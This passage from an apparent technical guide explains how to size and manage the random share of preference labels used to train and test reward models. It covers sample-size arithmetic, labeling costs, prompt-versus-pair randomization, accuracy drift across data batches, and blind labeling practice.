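1. Choose the smallest group that the random labels must find, as a share q of the pool. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 3/q labels.
2. Choose the margin of error w for the test set. With an expected accuracy of a, it takes 1.96² · a(1 − a)/w² labels.
3. Add the two numbers if the test labels stay out of training. If each round's random labels first test the current model and then join the training set, take the larger number instead.
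4. Divide by the budget B.

Step 3 adds the numbers because the team can learn from a held-out label that a group exists but can't train the model on that label. For step 2, *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) recommends stating sample sizes directly, because a margin of 5 points at 95 percent confidence just means a random sample of 385. That size assumes the worst case, an accuracy of 50 percent. If a reward model agrees with judges on about 75 percent of pairs, 290 labels are enough for the same margin.

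| Smallest group to find | Margin of error | Random labels needed | r at B = 1,000 | r at B = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the pool | 7 points | 60 + 150 = 210 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 1% of the pool | 5 points | 300 + 290 = 590 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% of the pool | 2 points | 3,000 + 1,800 = 4,800 | impossible | 0.24 |

A fixed share of 0.2 would suit neither budget if the team needs the number of random labels in the middle row. With 1,000 labels, it gives 200 random ones, about a third of what the team needs. With 20,000, it gives 4,000, nearly seven times as many as the team needs. The larger project could use the extra labels to look for rarer groups, but the team should collect them only if it has decided to do that.

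The smaller project has to compromise. It could accept the requirements in the top row, or reuse its test labels for training, which would lower r in the middle row from 0.59 to 0.30. If a particular rare group matters, the team can sample it separately.

Finding one pair from a group is also a low standard. About 300 random labels for discovery give a team a 95 percent chance of finding at least one pair from a group that makes up 1 percent of the data, but the same chance of finding at least five takes about 920. That is less than 5 percent of the larger budget but nearly all of the smaller one.

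### Adjusting the share after the first round

The calculated share is a minimum for a team that trusts its uncertainty scores. A larger share is sensible until someone has tested those scores. Splitting the first round's training labels evenly between random and targeted selection allows a fair comparison. The team trains one model on each half, with the same starting labels, and measures both on held-out random pairs.

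If the targeted labels produce the better model, the team can lower r toward the calculated minimum. If the random labels do, the team should raise r or try another selection rule. A small test set often won't show which model is better. If the two models disagree on 10 percent of pairs, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points with 290 test labels and 0.75 points with 1,800. The smaller test set can therefore detect only differences of around 4 points or more. An inconclusive result is a reason to leave r unchanged.

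The team can use the same random labels to check whether the model's confidence is justified, with no further labeling. Suppose that in each of 100 random pairs, the model gives one response at least a 95 percent probability of being preferred. If that confidence is justified, judges should disagree with the model on about five pairs or fewer. Fifteen disagreements would be strong evidence that uncertainty sampling is skipping pairs the model gets wrong. The team should read those pairs to see whether the mistakes are concentrated on one topic, in which case a quota for that topic is a better remedy than a larger random share, which suits scattered mistakes.

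This test needs pairs chosen without the model's help. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, lists the lack of a sample chosen this way among its limitations. The researchers used a language model's labels to enrich the 5,000 comments that people annotated, including the test set. They say an independent sample could change the absolute scores, but they expect the ranking of human and model labels to hold.

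### What the insurance costs

A simple model gives a rough price for the random share. Assume that labels add up, with each random label worth 1 and each targeted label worth v. The mix is then worth B · ((1 − r) · v + r), while pure uncertainty sampling is worth B · v. The ratio of the two is

1 − r + r/v.

| Value of a targeted label, in random labels | Effect of r = 0.2, relative to pure uncertainty sampling |
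|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −10% |
| 2.6 | −12% |
| 6.4 | −17% |

The 2.6 is OpenAI's estimate for math solutions. The 6.4 comes from *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which ranks prompts by how much the predicted preference varies across pairs of answers. On UltraFeedback, a model trained on pairs from the top 10 percent of prompts did better than a model trained on all the data, which peaked after 64.4 percent of it. But the comparison lacks a model trained on a random 10 percent, which might also have done well, so 6.4 is probably too high.

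Under this model, a mix is never the best choice on average. Suppose v is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5. Pure uncertainty sampling is then worth 1.25 per label on average, and a mix with r = 0.2 is worth 1.20. The mix lowers the average by 4 percent but raises the value in the bad case from 0.5 to 0.6. A team that cares only about the average should use whichever pure policy has the higher expected value, but a team that can't accept the bad case has a reason to mix.

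The values of real labels don't simply add up. The thousandth label from the same uncertain region is usually worth less than the first, and a random label can reveal a group that uncertainty sampling then explores. Both effects favor mixing, which is how a mix could beat both pure policies in the tests on rare, scattered positives. But held-out test labels add nothing to training, so if all the random labels are held out, a random share of 0.2 reduces the labels' total training value by 20 percent, whatever v is.

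The choice of share also depends on labeling prices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that human annotation of a preference pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, the 590 random labels in the middle row would cost between $59 and $413. Near-ties may well take longer to judge than random pairs. If a near-tie cost $0.60 and a random pair $0.20, a targeted label worth two random ones would be worth only two-thirds as much per dollar as a random one. Teams that pay by the hour should therefore calculate v per dollar.

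### Random prompts or random pairs

In preference data, a team can randomize the prompt, the choice of two answers to compare, or both.

| Prompt | Pair of answers | What the labels can reveal | Fair test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Neglected topics, and confident mistakes on any topic | Yes |
| Random | Most uncertain | Neglected topics | No |
| Most uncertain | Random | Confident mistakes on topics the rule already selects | No |

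Choosing both prompts and pairs at random is the safest option for the random share, and the only one of the three that gives a fair test set without weights. Random prompts with uncertain pairs are a reasonable compromise for training if the main worry is missing a topic. They won't reliably reveal a bias such as preferring the longer answer, because the model may be confident about the pairs where that bias makes it wrong.

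For the random share to represent traffic, a team should draw a prompt first and then one pair from its answers. Drawing uniformly from all pairs would select a prompt with eight answers 28 times as often as a prompt with two, because eight answers form 28 pairs and two answers form only one.

Selecting prompts by reward score can badly distort the data. When Nie and colleagues chose prompts for reinforcement learning, they found that the usual rule over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. The rule takes the prompts whose answers have the lowest average scores, on the assumption that those prompts are hard, but longer conversations receive systematically lower scores. The team switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. Comparing the selected prompts with a random sample of traffic is an easy way to catch such a distortion and needs no human preference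 labels.

Trials have not tested the two choices separately. Oh and colleagues compared a rule that filters both prompts and pairs with one that filters neither, so we can't tell from their results which step mattered.

Test sets should share no prompts with the training data. Two pairs from the same prompt can share an answer, so putting one in training and the other in the test set makes the test too easy. Zhao and Jun reserved 1,000 prompts that didn't appear in their selection pool.

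### Redrawing the random labels

A random sample represents the pool it came from. Reinforcement learning changes the policy (the model whose answers the reward model scores), so the pairs that matter also change. Nie and colleagues measured how well successive reward models predicted human preferences in four batches of data from late 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent for batches in which annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation.

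| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A team that kept testing the November model on September pairs would report 73 percent accuracy, although the model achieved only 62 percent on the next batch. For conversations that annotators held live with the model, accuracy on unseen batches was between 50 and 55 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

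The change of policy may not explain the whole drop. The September model lost about 15 points on the next batch and then stayed level, whereas gradual drift should cause a gradual decline. Each batch may have had its own peculiarities, or training and test pairs within a batch may have been unusually similar. In either case, results on the old pairs overstate how well the model will do on new ones.

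If a project with 20,000 labels trains against ten successive policies and tests each one on a fresh sample with a 5-point margin of error, it needs 2,900 test labels, or 14.5 percent of its budget. Those labels can join the training set after each test, so the project doesn't need a separate sample to search for rare groups. A project with 1,000 labels doesn't have enough to test every policy this precisely, so it should save most of its test labels for the final one.

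Redrawing the random sample is most valuable when the reward model's scores are unusually high. The twelfth version of Meta's chat model won 70.7 percent of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent in a live test. The team blamed overfitting to the reward model and now treats win rates above 65 percent as a warning. Having people judge a few hundred random pairs of the new model's answers would test the reward model directly before release.

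### Records and blind labeling

Teams need to record how each labeled item was chosen at the time they draw it. When both the prompt and the pair are drawn at random, the selection probability is the chance of drawing the prompt times the chance of drawing the pair. If a team draws 200 of 10,000 prompts and one of 28 pairs for each, the selection probability is 0.02/28, or about 0.0007. The record should also include the round, the policy version, and whether the item came from the random draw.

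Quotas change these probabilities. If first turns make up 2 percent of traffic and a quota raises them to 10 percent of the sample, each first turn is about 5.4 times as likely to be selected as any other turn. Markov and colleagues' re-weighting has a similar effect, because they made sampling weights proportional to the square root of the sample count. If that means the count for each metadata group, a group 100 times as large as another gets only 10 times the weight, so each item in the smaller group is 10 times as likely to be selected. A team can correct for either rule later only if it knows which items the rule affected.

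Annotators shouldn't know which items are random. If they know that certain pairs measure the reward model's accuracy, they may judge those pairs more carefully, which would give the test labels a different error rate from the training labels. To prevent this, the order from the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois merges the three samples and withholds the source and earlier coding of every document. For preference pairs, the equivalent is a single shuffled queue with the same instructions and pay for every item, no model scores on the screen, and the two answers in random order. Annotators should also have to record any pair they skip, since unrecorded skips change the selection probabilities.

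Blind labeling doesn't make single judgments reliable. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set, then trained on the pairs where all three agreed. When they tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, training appeared to make no difference, with accuracy at 59.0 percent before and after. When they tested on unanimous pairs, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 70.9 percent.

A test set of only unanimous pairs, those on which all labelers agree, is not a random sample because it leaves out the pairs that people find difficult. A team can collect three labels for every test pair and report accuracy against the majority label, first on all pairs and then on the unanimous ones alone. For 290 test pairs this takes 870 labels, which is about 4 percent of a budget of 20,000 labels and 87 percent of a budget of 1,000.
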